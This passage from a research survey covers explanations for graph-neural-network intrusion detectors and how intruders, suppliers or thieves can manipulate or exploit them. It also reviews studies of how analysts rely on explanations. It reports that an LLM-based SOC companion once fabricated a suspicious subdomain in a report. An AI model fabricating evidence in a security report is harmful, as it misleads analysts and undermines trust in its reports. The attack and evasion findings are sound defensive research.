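Another problem is that GNNExplainer and VA-TGExplainer, as the paper describes them, use the type of event that actually occurred as their target, so they favour edges that make this type more probable. A higher probability means a lower anomaly score. Taken literally, this means the two explainers select the context that made the event look normal, but the analyst wants to know what made it look strange. The modified GraphMask has a better objective because it is designed to preserve the anomaly score. The removal table therefore deserves more weight than the two fidelity scores.

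### Unstable masks and a well-explained false alarm

Dhanuka and Rastogi noticed that small changes in the starting values could lead to different edges, especially when the graph offered several routes to the same conclusion. They did not measure how often this happened and left tests across random seeds and comparisons with random edges for future work.

VA-TGExplainer, their response to the problem, learns a range of plausible weights for each edge instead of a single weight, then averages samples drawn from that range. If either of two edges would be enough for an alert, both should get a medium score, whereas GNNExplainer might return only one of them. This is an improvement, but a medium score is ambiguous, because an edge with a weak influence of its own could also receive one. The width of the range might help to distinguish the two cases, but the system does not yet show it to the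 analyst. For one complicated event, the method gave medium scores to so many edges that the researchers considered showing only the top two, which would bring back the original problem.

After the attack, KAIROS also flagged some harmless events in which a maintenance process did something unusual. The explainer correctly attributed these alerts to the unusual behaviour. Dhanuka and Rastogi warn that such an explanation can make a false alarm look justified, but they add that an analyst may recognise the maintenance process and realise that the detector is too sensitive. The outcome depends on how well the analyst knows the system, and the study does not show how often each outcome occurs.

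The PROVEX researchers cite their own analysis and feedback from peers as evidence that the explanations are useful. They ran no formal user study and had not yet built the dashboard where analysts would see the explanations. There is therefore some evidence that the explanations are faithful and agree with one known attack, but none that they help analysts work faster or make better decisions.

### Readable features and the distance to an attack

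*Interpreting GNN-based IDS Detections Using Provenance Graph Structural Features* presents ProvExplainer, whose surrogate tree imitates a GNN detector using features that people can understand. One such feature might be the number of files a process writes. A rule based on that number is easier to discuss than a mask over thousands of edges.

Its evaluation covers more than most. The researchers measured how often the tree's predictions matched the GNN's, tested the fidelity of the explanations, and compared the explanations with documented attack entities using precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted items that belong to the attack, and recall is the share of the attack's items that the explanation highlights. High values on both would save an investigator work, even if the GNN had reached its decision in some other way. But the method is weak on patterns it has not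 seen before, and detecting new attacks is the main reason to use an anomaly detector.

ProvExplainer also has a score for "human actionability", measured without human participants as the distance in the graph between the highlighted items and the attack. A short distance plausibly means fewer steps for an investigator, but the score leaves out the time needed to read and judge each step.

*ORTHRUS* describes more fully what such a score should measure. Its "quality of attribution" is the effort an analyst needs to investigate a detector's output, find the root cause, understand the consequences and dismiss false alarms. The paper argues that earlier provenance detectors often produced a lot of output unrelated to the attack. If the subgraph an analyst receives is mostly irrelevant, highlighting a few edges helps, but flagging fewer irrelevant nodes to begin with may help more.

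### Network flows

Explanations of network-flow detectors depend heavily on what the graph's edges mean. Some detectors use machines as nodes and connections as edges, so an explanatory subgraph can show which machine contacted which. Others use flows as nodes and join those with similar statistics, so an analyst cannot trace an attack along the edges. For these detectors, scores for individual attributes, such as the port or the number of bytes, are more informative than a subgraph.

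Agreement among several explainers may suggest that the explanation of an alert is stable, but it doesn't show whether the traffic is malicious. Explainers can agree perfectly about why a detector flagged a harmless nightly backup, for example, so their agreement is not a good reason to give an alert a higher priority.

The clearest practical results on network traffic are still the shortcuts that Trustee's surrogate trees exposed, such as one detector's reliance on the time-to-live counter. These findings helped detector developers. For network flows too, it is still unclear how much explanations help the analysts who respond to alerts.

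### How long explanations take

Ganz and colleagues timed each explainer on source code, and Dhanuka and Rastogi timed theirs on events from CADETS. The hardware and graphs differ, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

| Explainer | Explained item | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Code graph | 0.1–0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | Code graph | 1.5–2.5 |
| GNNExplainer | Code graph | 4.0–8.9 |
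| PGExplainer, after training | Code graph | 1.2–47 |
| Graph-LRP | Code graph | 19–33 |
| GraphMask, fitted per event | CADETS event | 1–2 |
| GNNExplainer | CADETS event | 2–3 |
| VA-TGExplainer | CADETS event | 3–5 |

PGExplainer's main advantage is meant to be its speed after training, and it was fast on the small graphs used for ILLUMINATI. On the double-free data, He and colleagues report 2.4 seconds for PGExplainer, 93 for GNNExplainer, 99 for ILLUMINATI and 292 for PGM-Explainer. But on ReVeal, whose graphs have a median of 333 nodes and 1,132 edges, PGExplainer took 47 seconds per graph and GNNExplainer took 5. Ganz and colleagues caution that such times depend on the implementation, so a SOC should measure them on its own graphs.

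The time per event also understates how long an analyst has to wait for PROVEX. Applying all three explainers to 125 events one after another would take 12 to 21 minutes. Dhanuka and Rastogi process windows in parallel where they can and put the usual delay at tens of seconds. When the GPU ran out of memory and the system switched to the CPU, a single explanation took about 30 seconds. They suggest explaining the most severe alerts immediately and the others later, which would suit an investigation but would leave most of a triage queue unexplained when the analyst first opens it.

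## Explanations when someone has reason to mislead

An explanation can be wrong because the explainer is weak or because the detector has learned a spurious pattern. In security, someone may also distort it deliberately. An intruder benefits when the analyst looks in the wrong place, and a supplier benefits when a poor detector looks sound. Accurate explanations are also risky, because a rival or an attacker can use them to learn how the detector works.

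### An intruder who shapes the graph

An intruder's actions on a monitored machine become part of the graph, so the intruder supplies some of the explainer's input. The example detector raises an alert when A (the web server starts a shell) occurs with B or C. Suppose it also raises one when A occurs with F, a connection from the shell to a well-known software site. An intruder who adds F still triggers the alert, but A with F is now another sufficient reason for it. An explainer that returns one small subgraph may return A with F, which looks like an administrator fetching an update.

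That explanation is faithful because the pair is enough to trigger the alert. The Shapley values also change, with B and C each dropping from 1/6 to 1/12 and A rising from 2/3 to 3/4. The counterfactual answer is more robust, since deleting A is still the only single deletion that stops the alert.

*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an attacker can change an explanation. The attacker could add or delete a few edges but had to leave the original explanatory edges in place, preserve the general pattern of links and keep the GNN's prediction correct. The attacker knew the explainer's objective and which edges it had returned, but not the model's weights. The table shows the share of the original explanatory edges missing from the explanation after two changes to each graph in Mutag, the set of molecules.

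| Explainer | Random changes, % of edges lost | Chosen changes, % of edges lost |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 35 | 65 |
| PGExplainer | 45 | 65 |
| GSAT | 26 | 70 |
| Gradients | 18 | 54 |
| CAM | 18 | 38 |

The attack was designed for mask-based explainers but also misled the methods in the last two rows, so a second explainer is a weaker check than it seems. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, where an attacker who knew everything about the model and the explainer optimised changes against PGExplainer that also misled GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and a gradient method.

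Whether these numbers show that explainers fail depends on an assumption. Li, Geisler and colleagues state it as a hypothesis: a small change that preserves the prediction very probably preserves the essence of what the model learned. If so, the explanation should hardly change. Edge F is a counterexample, because the detector's prediction has a new basis, which a faithful explainer may report. A score that counts lost edges cannot distinguish this case from one in which the explainer is wrong. The analyst is misled either way, but a better explainer would help only in the second case.

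The threat is probably narrower than the table suggests. An intruder can usually add events to an audit log but not delete them, and each added event must actually happen, which leaves its own trace. The attack's steps also stay in the log, so an analyst who follows the shell's activity will still find them. Most importantly, an intruder who can manipulate the graph this precisely would normally prefer to avoid the alert. Manipulating the explanation makes most sense when an alert is hard to avoid but easy to dismiss, as it may be in a queue full of benign triggers. It can also shift blame to others. Li, Pang and colleagues describe a malicious account that connects itself to ordinary users, after which the explanation presents those users as the suspicious connections.

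Post-hoc explanations are probably easier to manipulate, since nothing in the detector depends on them. But the failure of a built-in explanation is worse, because an intruder who misdirects the extractor of a self-explainable GNN may suppress the alert as well as distort the explanation. The 70% for GSAT does not show which risk is larger, because the researchers ran it as an explainer for a separately trained GNN.

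### What certified explainers guarantee

Two simple defences did not work in the 2024 study. Comparing the altered graphs with the originals revealed little, because their similarity was above 0.95. Hiding the explainer's objective helped somewhat, but an attacker who guessed at it still displaced 43% to 49% of the explanatory edges on the molecules. Hardening the detector is more promising. Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, tested six GNN architectures on five datasets and found that most defences against attacks on predictions also improved the scores of post-hoc explanations, although an explanation can still change when the detector's label does not.

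XGNNCert, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, comes with a proof of how far an attacker can move its output. It works by voting:

1. A hash function assigns every possible edge, whether or not it exists, to one of T groups, for example 70.
2. For each group, the method builds a graph from the real edges in that group. It then adds filler, consisting of every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups.
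3. The GNN classifies all T graphs, and the majority decides the label.
4. An explainer scores the edges in each graph that agreed with the majority. An edge receives a vote whenever its score is near the top, and the real edges with the most votes become the explanation.

The filler is the same whatever the attacker does, so adding or deleting one edge alters only one of the T graphs. M changes can therefore take at most M votes from an edge in the explanation and give at most M to a rival. The edge is safe if

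(its votes) − (the rival's votes) > 2M

An edge with 18 votes against a rival's 7 keeps its lead after any five changes. The rivals include edges the attacker could add. A similar vote count protects the label.

On artificial graphs where the correct explanation has five edges, the proof guarantees that at least two of them remain when an attacker changes 6.2 edges on average, though any other edges could replace the remaining three. Actual attacks did much less damage than the guarantee allows. Changing two edges displaced 7% of the explanation, compared with 48% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a proof.

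The proof's conditions are hard to meet in intrusion detection. It assumes that the attacker changes only edges between existing nodes, but an intruder who starts a process or opens a new connection usually adds a node. The amount of filler also grows with the square of the number of nodes. A provenance graph with 10,000 nodes has about 50 million possible edges, so each of the 70 graphs would need about 15 million edges of filler, or roughly a billion in total. The accuracy of one GNN on a set of molecules fell from 80.0% to 71.4% at best, although the paper reports that the method does not compromise predictive performance. The proof also covers only the stability of an explanation, so one that was false before an attack stays false under it.

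A guarantee that the stated reason stays true seems closer to what an investigator needs than XGNNCert's guarantee that the explainer keeps returning much the same edges. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) looks for a subgraph that is sufficient and necessary for a node's classification, and that remains so after a set amount of disturbance to the graph. On the server, A with B would remain sufficient however many decoys the intruder added, and necessary unless the decoys opened a route to the alert that avoids A, but the analyst would still not learn about C.

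*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) presents an explainer for networks of sensors and machines, and a bound on its stability that depends on the size of the noise. The explainer stayed more stable than GNNExplainer as the noise grew. This is useful when sensors are faulty, but an intruder can search for the change that does the most damage, and stability under noise is weak evidence that the explainer would withstand such a change.

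### A supplier who wants its model to look sound

A supplier has far more control than an intruder, because it chooses the detector, the explainer and what the customer sees. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail when the provider and the recipient want different things. This conflict is common, because people often ask for an explanation in order to challenge a decision or check up on whoever made it. Post-hoc methods can give many explanations of one decision, depending on the algorithm, its settings and the data used for comparison, and there is no agreed true explanation to judge them against. The provider can therefore pick the most convenient one, and the recipient has no firm ground for objecting. On this view, a better algorithm would not help, because the provider would still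 be able to choose among explanations.

The supplier can mislead without saying anything false. For example, a detector might raise an alert when A occurs with either B or E, where E is the scheduler's temporary file. Relying on E is an embarrassing shortcut. A, B and E are all present on the example server, so the supplier can show A with B as the explanation. This explanation is sufficient, contains nothing superfluous and passes the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). Only a record with A and E but without B would expose the shortcut, and the supplier chooses which records to demonstrate.

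A buyer can limit the supplier's choice of explanation by specifying the explainer, its settings and the test records in the contract. This answers much of the objection, though a supplier who knows the test in advance can train for it. In everyday triage, the two sides' interests are not really opposed, since a supplier whose product misses attacks will lose customers. This is least true straight after a missed intrusion, when they may be arguing over who pays.

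*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether an outside auditor could catch a dishonest supplier. The auditor collects many cases, each with the model's decision and a local explanation, which is a simple rule meant to describe the model in a region around that case. The auditor then checks whether the rule agrees with the model's decisions on other cases in the same region. The paper proves that the number of cases needed can become impractically large when the regions are small, as they tend to be for data with many attributes.

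If each region covers one case in 100,000, an auditor with 10,000 random cases will find on average 0.1 other cases in any given region. About nine in ten explanations will therefore have no other case to be compared with, and the supplier could have invented them. Attack graphs are rare in ordinary traffic, so a SOC that pooled its own alerts would often have the same problem.

The difficulty shrinks if the auditor can construct cases instead of waiting for them. Azzolin and colleagues used a similar set-up to test EST on falsified explanations, but their auditor could submit altered versions of the same graph and caught many of the false explanations. For a security buyer, permission to submit altered graphs is therefore more useful than a large archive of explained alerts. The answers must come from the same model that the customer runs, because the supplier could otherwise keep a more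 presentable model for audits.

Whether built-in or post-hoc explanations are easier to manipulate depends on who produces them. A supplier can manipulate a post-hoc explanation more easily, because it only has to change a setting and can leave the detector untouched. A built-in explanation gives the supplier fewer choices after training, but the supplier can still train the model to give false explanations, and customers may trust these more because they are built in. A post-hoc explainer that the customer chooses and runs is safer than either, provided the supplier grants enough access.

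### A customer or rival who copies the detector

A supplier that answers queries about its detector also gives away information about it. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, tested how much explanations add to what the labels reveal. Their method, EGSteal, submits graphs to a GNN and receives a label and an importance score for every node. It then trains a copy to minimise

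(error on the labels) + λ · (disagreement about the ranking of the nodes)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The copy thus learns which parts of a graph mattered as well as what the answer was. EGSteal also makes extra training examples by altering nodes that the explanation ranks as unimportant and keeping the label, which saves queries.

The tests used molecules. On the NCI1 dataset, the copy agreed with the original on 87.8% of test graphs, compared with 80.4% for the best competing method and 76.2% for a plain copy trained on labels. On two datasets with very unequal classes, however, some competing methods agreed with the original slightly more often than this copy did. On a dataset similar to NCI1, showing the output of a CAM-type explainer raised agreement by 11.6 percentage points over the plain copy, while showing GNNExplainer's output raised it by 3.4. Part of that gap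 may arise because the copy itself used the CAM-type method.

EGSteal works only to the extent that the explanations are faithful. If a detector reported the harmless log entry D as its reason, the thief would treat A and B as unimportant, alter them, keep the label "attack" and train the copy on wrongly labelled examples. A supplier therefore cannot easily offer explanations that help honest analysts without also helping dishonest ones.

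A copy is valuable to a competitor, and an intruder can use one to practise without setting off alerts. Explanations can also point to blind spots directly. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection*, simulated attackers who hide malicious connections among ordinary ones, and used explainers to choose the ordinary traffic. They measured

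severity = 1 − (share of malicious flows caught after the change) / (share caught before)

On traffic from five botnets, severity averaged 0.30 when the added traffic was random and 0.42 when integrated gradients selected it. A detector that used to catch 90 of 100 malicious flows would catch 63 with the random traffic and 52 with the selected traffic. GNNExplainer and GraphMask gave 0.27, no better than random traffic. On a second dataset, with attacks on connected devices, integrated gradients again had the highest average severity, 0.20 against 0.13 for random traffic.

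The researchers treat higher severity as a sign of a more accurate explainer, which is doubtful because an explainer might accurately describe why a flow raised an alert and still give little help in hiding it. They also assume that the attacker cannot see the detector's parameters, but the explainers in the experiment ran on the detector itself, and integrated gradients needs its gradients. A real outsider would need a copy of the detector or a supplier that publishes the explainer's scores.

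Random traffic caused most of the damage here, so keeping explanations secret would leave most of the weakness in place. Training the detector on manipulated graphs helps more. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this raised the average detection rate for one botnet under such an attack from 2.7% to 92.6%, though no hardened detector was perfect.

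Switching explanations off does not stop the leak either. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that attackers can sometimes derive their own explanations from a model's predictions, or obtain reports written for somebody else. An alert ticket that a SOC forwards to a contractor could be such a report. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. They also ask researchers to compare each attack with the same attack carried out without the explanation, because many studies change the attack method when they add the explanation.

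Some of the reviewed attacks reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, which would matter for a detector trained on several customers' logs. *DeepLeak* (2026) measured this leakage for 15 explanation methods, none of them specific to graphs. Clipping the explanation scores, adding noise to them and masking parts of them reduced the leakage by up to 95% with little loss of usefulness.

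Ma and colleagues tested only post-hoc explainers, so no direct comparison with built-in explanations exists. A faithful built-in explanation probably reveals more, because the classifier predicts from it and a thief could train a copy on it. But a supplier can hide either kind from outsiders without changing the detector. The best argument for showing explanations anyway is that a thief can already make a fairly good copy from labels alone, as the 76.2% on NCI1 suggests, and that an intruder seldom sees a SOC's alerts. The risk is greatest for a detector sold as an online service, because any subscriber can submit graphs and read the explanations.

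## What analysts need before they can rely on an explanation

An explanation can be faithful to the detector and hard to manipulate, yet still lead an analyst to a worse decision. Experiments on the model alone cannot show whether it does, because that depends on how people respond to the explanation.

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will do its job, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as escalating an alert because the detector raised it. An analyst can rely on a detector without trusting it, for example by escalating everything it flags because company policy requires it. Another may trust the detector but still check every alert by hand. Trust is calibrated when reliance rises and falls with how often the system is right.

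### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Suppose 10 of 100 alerts concern real attacks. If explanations persuade an analyst to accept all 100, the analyst catches every attack but also treats 90 harmless events as attacks, and may take a working server offline. An analyst who accepts 10 alerts at random relies on the system about as often as they should, but catches only one attack on average. Analysts therefore need to judge each alert separately, and an explanation helps only if it gives them some way to tell correct alerts from false ones.

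In practice the proportion of real attacks is usually much lower. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues point out in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) that even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For example, if 100 of a million events belong to attacks, a detector that flags 99% of the attack events and 1% of the harmless ones will flag 99 attack events and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its alerts are right, so an explanation that made every alert more convincing would mislead the analyst about 99 times in 100.

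Faithfulness does not prevent this: the accurate explanations of KAIROS's false alarms could make those alarms look justified.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to separate good reliance from bad. A participant first judges an alert alone, then sees the system's advice and decides again.

Relative AI reliance = (switches to the system's correct answer) / (alerts on which the person was first wrong and the system right)

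Relative self-reliance = (correct answers the person kept) / (alerts on which the person was first right and the system wrong)

Someone who always defers to the system scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who never defers scores 0 and 1. An explanation that is merely persuasive raises the first score and lowers the second, while one that helps people recognise the system's mistakes can raise the first without lowering the second.

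### What practitioners say they want

For *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts, so the answers reflect the views of the people who buy and build tools more than those of the people who triage alerts.

The analysts cared more about whether a tool was right than about its opacity, and false positives were the errors they would not tolerate. They expected every tool to miss some attacks and ran several to compensate, but said customers would abandon a tool that raised too many false alarms. Adding an explainer to such a tool therefore doesn't solve the bigger problem, unless it helps people clear false alarms faster.

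Participants were also less sure than researchers usually are that written rules are easy to understand. A rule shows which condition triggered an alert, but a large set of rules written by someone else can be as hard to understand as a model. One manager said that staff who can't make sense of an alert look for whoever wrote the signature. This slightly weakens the case for interpretable models, since the analyst on shift may not understand a model that its designer can read.

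Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether a model had learned the right things, and nine wanted them to understand the attack. Mink and colleagues conclude that existing methods, such as highlighting the features that mattered, are better for checking the model. One manager said that for most people a machine-learning alert is "like a check engine light", because it shows that something is wrong and they then have to find out what. This manager wanted to know which addresses to block and which ports to close before an intruder could reach the next machine, but warned that specific advice is riskier than a general explanation. Another manager saw little need for such advice because their organisation already had approved playbooks, and a tool's suggestions might conflict with them.

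The researchers also described four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address in question. For each kind, 14 to 16 participants thought it would help, but only three to seven had seen it in a tool. Participants disagreed about confidence scores, though none expected one to help them understand an attack. A manager would use the scores to set a policy, such as investigating by hand anything below 70%, while a researcher said that a score of 72% makes security people nervous because they want a yes or a no.

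Similar past cases could help find missed attacks, a use that developers of explainers seldom mention. If a detector flags traffic today that it let through two weeks ago, an engineer would also recheck the earlier traffic, because the model may have improved since and the first case may have been an attack that nobody noticed.

Another engineer feared that a wrong explanation could convince an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. But few participants worried about deliberate manipulation, and only four named resistance to attackers as a factor in choosing a tool.

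In the larger study, Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. They found some participants by asking others to pass on the invitation, which favours people with good professional contacts. They report that analysts were consistently willing to accept less accurate outputs when the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. In support, they quote one analyst who argued that additional information with 60% accuracy would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong.

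That argument works only if analysts can tell which 40% to discard. Experience may not teach them this, because they may never find out that they wrongly closed an alert. Their willingness to accept a weaker detector because its explanations look relevant also carries a risk, since a supplier can make explanations look more relevant without improving the detector.

The interviewees asked for context more than anything else. When told that a model had 92% confidence in a phishing attack, one wanted to know which logs or past incidents that number was based on. Others wanted information about the organisation, such as the importance of a machine or the role of its user. A GNN explainer cannot supply this information if it is not in the graph.

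Rastogi and colleagues also propose a curve on which trust rises as explanations become more detailed, then falls once the detail overwhelms the reader. They rated the trust and the level of detail that interviewees talked about, then plotted the averages. The curve is plausible as a summary of attitudes, but it cannot show whether the trust was deserved. In their small simulation, analysts triaged ten alerts. With explanations adapted to the analyst's tier, the average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time instead of 64%. The paper does not give the number of participants, and matching a model's confidence is a poor test of calibration because the model may be confident and wrong.

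### Different needs at different tiers

Interviewees described different needs depending on their work. The last column applies these needs to the invented server, where the web server started a shell (A), which read the password file (B) and connected to an outside address (C).

| Tier | What analysts asked for | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, triage | A short summary, known signs of attack, a next step | "The web server started a shell that contacted an unknown address. Escalate." |
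| 2, investigation | A timeline, links to other alerts and systems, threat intelligence | The order of A, B and C, and other machines that contacted the same address |
| 3, hunting and rule refinement | The model's internals, its uncertainty, its version | Whether the alert remains without B or without C, and which version of the model raised it |

The tier 3 row is based on only four interviews. Experience mattered as well as tier. Several people with more than three years in a SOC had little use for step-by-step guidance but thought it would help newcomers. Analysts in different tiers may also have access to different data, so an explanation written for tier 3 may name a file or user that a tier 1 analyst is not allowed to see.

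Participants in all tiers rarely mentioned using charts of feature scores during live work. They also reasoned about incidents, which may produce a dozen alerts, whereas most explainers cover one decision at a time. A mask over the edges that made one event look unusual does not show how that event relates to a phishing email from the previous day.

Rastogi and colleagues suspect that an unsuitable explanation causes different problems for analysts in different tiers. Tier 1 analysts might follow an authoritative explanation they do not fully understand, and tier 3 analysts might ignore a system whose explanations look simplistic. Interviews cannot test this, because people are poor judges of when they trust too much.

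### Choosing what to show

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested *ContextBuddy*, an assistant that picks which attributes of a network alert a person should see, such as packet counts or payload properties. It learned by imitating simulated analysts, because records of how real analysts investigate are scarce. Thirteen people classified alerts, once with every attribute shown and once with only those ContextBuddy had picked. The screen showed SHAP scores as evidence for and against each type of attack, but did not recommend a verdict.

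When participants saw ContextBuddy's selection of attributes instead of all of them, their accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and their average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Each participant judged four alerts in each condition, and the number of correct answers rose from 34 to 45 out of 52. Seven of the eleven additional correct answers came from false alarms, the error the practitioners complained about most. Seven of the 13 participants recognised the false alarm with ContextBuddy's selection, and none did when all the attributes were displayed.

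Trust did not rise along with accuracy. Participants rated their trust in the explanations at 5.23 when they saw everything and 4.95 when they saw the selection. The difference is small, but a designer who measured success by trust ratings would have missed the improvement in accuracy.

Twelve of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system, and the detector was not a GNN. Participants seem to have had explanations in both conditions, so the experiment shows the benefit of a good selection rather than of explanations themselves. In a third condition, they could switch between the selection and the full set, and accuracy fell back to 65.4%. That condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. The results at least suggest that, in GNN explanations, leaving out irrelevant edges matters as much as including relevant ones, especially for beginners.

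### Bars, sentences and counterfactuals

The form of an explanation may matter too. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four forms with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students who had a background in security. Each person triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each form:

- a bar showing the system's confidence
- a rationale of two or three sentences
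- a counterfactual, such as "if the source address were not on a threat list, this alert would have a lower priority", with sliders to try other changes
- a hybrid, which showed the bar first and the rationale on request

| Form | Accuracy, % | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Self-reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65 | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Rationale | 71 | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
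| Counterfactual | 78 | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82 | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The hybrid was the most accurate, but not significantly more accurate than the counterfactual, which was slower and more tiring. Participants read the rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them without question, which fits the suspicion about tier 1 analysts. The counterfactuals are especially relevant here because methods such as CF-GNNExplainer could produce the raw material for them. One participant called counterfactuals the clearest way to test whether the system's logic matched their own.

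Rajhans labels the last column "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so it would be just as high if they had trusted bad advice. The paper does not separate the results for right and wrong recommendations. No group worked without an explanation, so it is unclear whether any of the four forms was better than none. The hybrid also led people to change their minds most often, on 23% of alerts. The paper calls these changes justified, but its definition counts every change, including those from a right answer to a wrong one. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the study's design advice as preliminary.

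### A dashboard against a conversation

Nguyen and colleagues separated correct advice from incorrect advice in a study of 57 people with some experience of AI, divided into three equal groups. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts from a detector of attacks on drones, which was right about 14 and wrong about six. The first group saw only the detector's verdict. The second also had a dashboard with feature scores, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes. The third could ask questions of a language model, which ran the same explanation methods and described the results in words.

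| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but agreeing with every verdict would have scored 0.70. The conversation group did barely better than that, and the dashboard group gained less than one alert in 20. People also became much less likely to keep a correct judgment when the verdict was wrong. In the conversation group, they kept it in only 11% of these cases, although they rated the conversation as slightly more useful than the dashboard.

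If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages imply that people without explanations accepted about 76% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. These shares were 93% and 70% with the dashboard, and 93% and 80% with the conversation. By this estimate, the dashboard helped people accept more good advice without making them accept more bad advice, while the conversation led them to accept more of both. The self-reliance scores are less favorable to the dashboard, but they are based on at most six alerts per person.

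The researchers suggest that fluent answers made people less inclined to look at the underlying data. This is plausible, but they tested only whether the three groups differed overall and did not directly compare the dashboard with the conversation. They chose the alerts so that the detector's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, which removed a clue that real analysts may have. The participants were not SOC analysts, who might have been harder to persuade. The researchers propose making people check a claim against a particular chart before they can confirm it, at least when the detector is unsure. In a busy queue, this check would use up some of the time the explanation was meant to save.

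### A companion in a working SOC

Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, observed analysts working on real alerts. During the 14-month study, two of the researchers joined a university's SOC as tier 1 analysts and built a companion that uses a language model. For each ticket, the companion searches the SOC's logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. In the last four months of the study, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of these.

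The analysts kept at least part of the companion's text on 91% of tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. They used the companion more for evidence than for judgment. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule about a tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, but the companion had no way to look this up.

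On 26 tickets, the analysts deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reason, but anyone who reads the ticket later will not see that there was any doubt.

At first, analysts used the companion for only three tickets in more than four weeks. Its text was correct, but they did not want to rely on its account of what a reputation service had reported. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks, analysts used it for almost half of all tickets, and they kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the tickets that had them. Three earlier tickets are too few for a proper comparison, and the companion also changed in other ways. Still, Banstola and colleagues argue convincingly that the screenshots helped because the language model could invent text about a web page but could not produce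 a picture of the page. For a GNN, the equivalent would be a link from each highlighted edge to the original log entry.

Some errors were hard to spot. In one report, the companion named a suspicious subdomain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from. In another, it reported malware on a machine because the alert's documentation happened to mention a sample of it. The researchers take the discovery of the invented subdomain as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but this is weak evidence because nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so any fabrication that fooled the analyst would be missing from the count.

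The estimated time saving of 30% to 50% is also uncertain, because it is partly based on analysts' memories of how long tickets used to take. Analysts used the companion voluntarily, so they may have chosen tickets that suited it. By the end, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That is clearly reliance, but the study did not include the accuracy check needed to tell whether it was calibrated.

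None of these studies showed working analysts a GNN's explanatory subgraph. PROVEX comes closest in its design, but it has had no user study. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues suggests that this weakness is general. Only a small part of its 87 core studies tested a system in production, and the representative studies in the category that includes GNNs and provenance graphs relied overwhelmingly on benchmarks or simulations. The best evidence about how analysts would respond to a subgraph therefore comes from studies of other kinds of explanation, mostly with participants who are not analysts.

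### From a subgraph to a written account

A raw explanatory subgraph consists of numbered nodes and weighted edges, which few analysts could use. Software has to turn it into an account of events, and each step of that conversion can introduce errors.

**Names.** The first step is to look up the process, file or address behind each node, so that "node 17 to node 42" becomes "the web server started a shell". A name doesn't prove identity, because an intruder can give a program the name of a harmless service. The description should also keep to logged events, such as "the shell wrote a file". Writing that "the shell installed a file to keep access" adds a purpose that no log records.

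**Timelines.** Sorting the events by time gives tier 2 analysts the sequence they ask for. Suppose the explainer returned A with C for the server:

- 11:02:10: the web server starts a shell
- 11:02:19: the shell connects to an outside address

Both lines are true, but the list leaves out that the shell read the password file at 11:02:14. Readers may also assume that each event in a timeline caused the next. It would be safer to draw the timeline from the full provenance graph and mark the events that the explainer returned, so that analysts do not assume an event never happened because the explainer left it out.

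Many tools attach labels from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A label can lead an analyst straight to the right countermeasure or to the wrong one. Rastogi and colleagues give an example of the narrative they recommend, written from three log lines, but most of its claims go beyond what those lines record.

| Claim in the narrative | What the three log lines show |
|---|---|
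| Access by brute force, meaning many guessed passwords | One failed password and no successful login |
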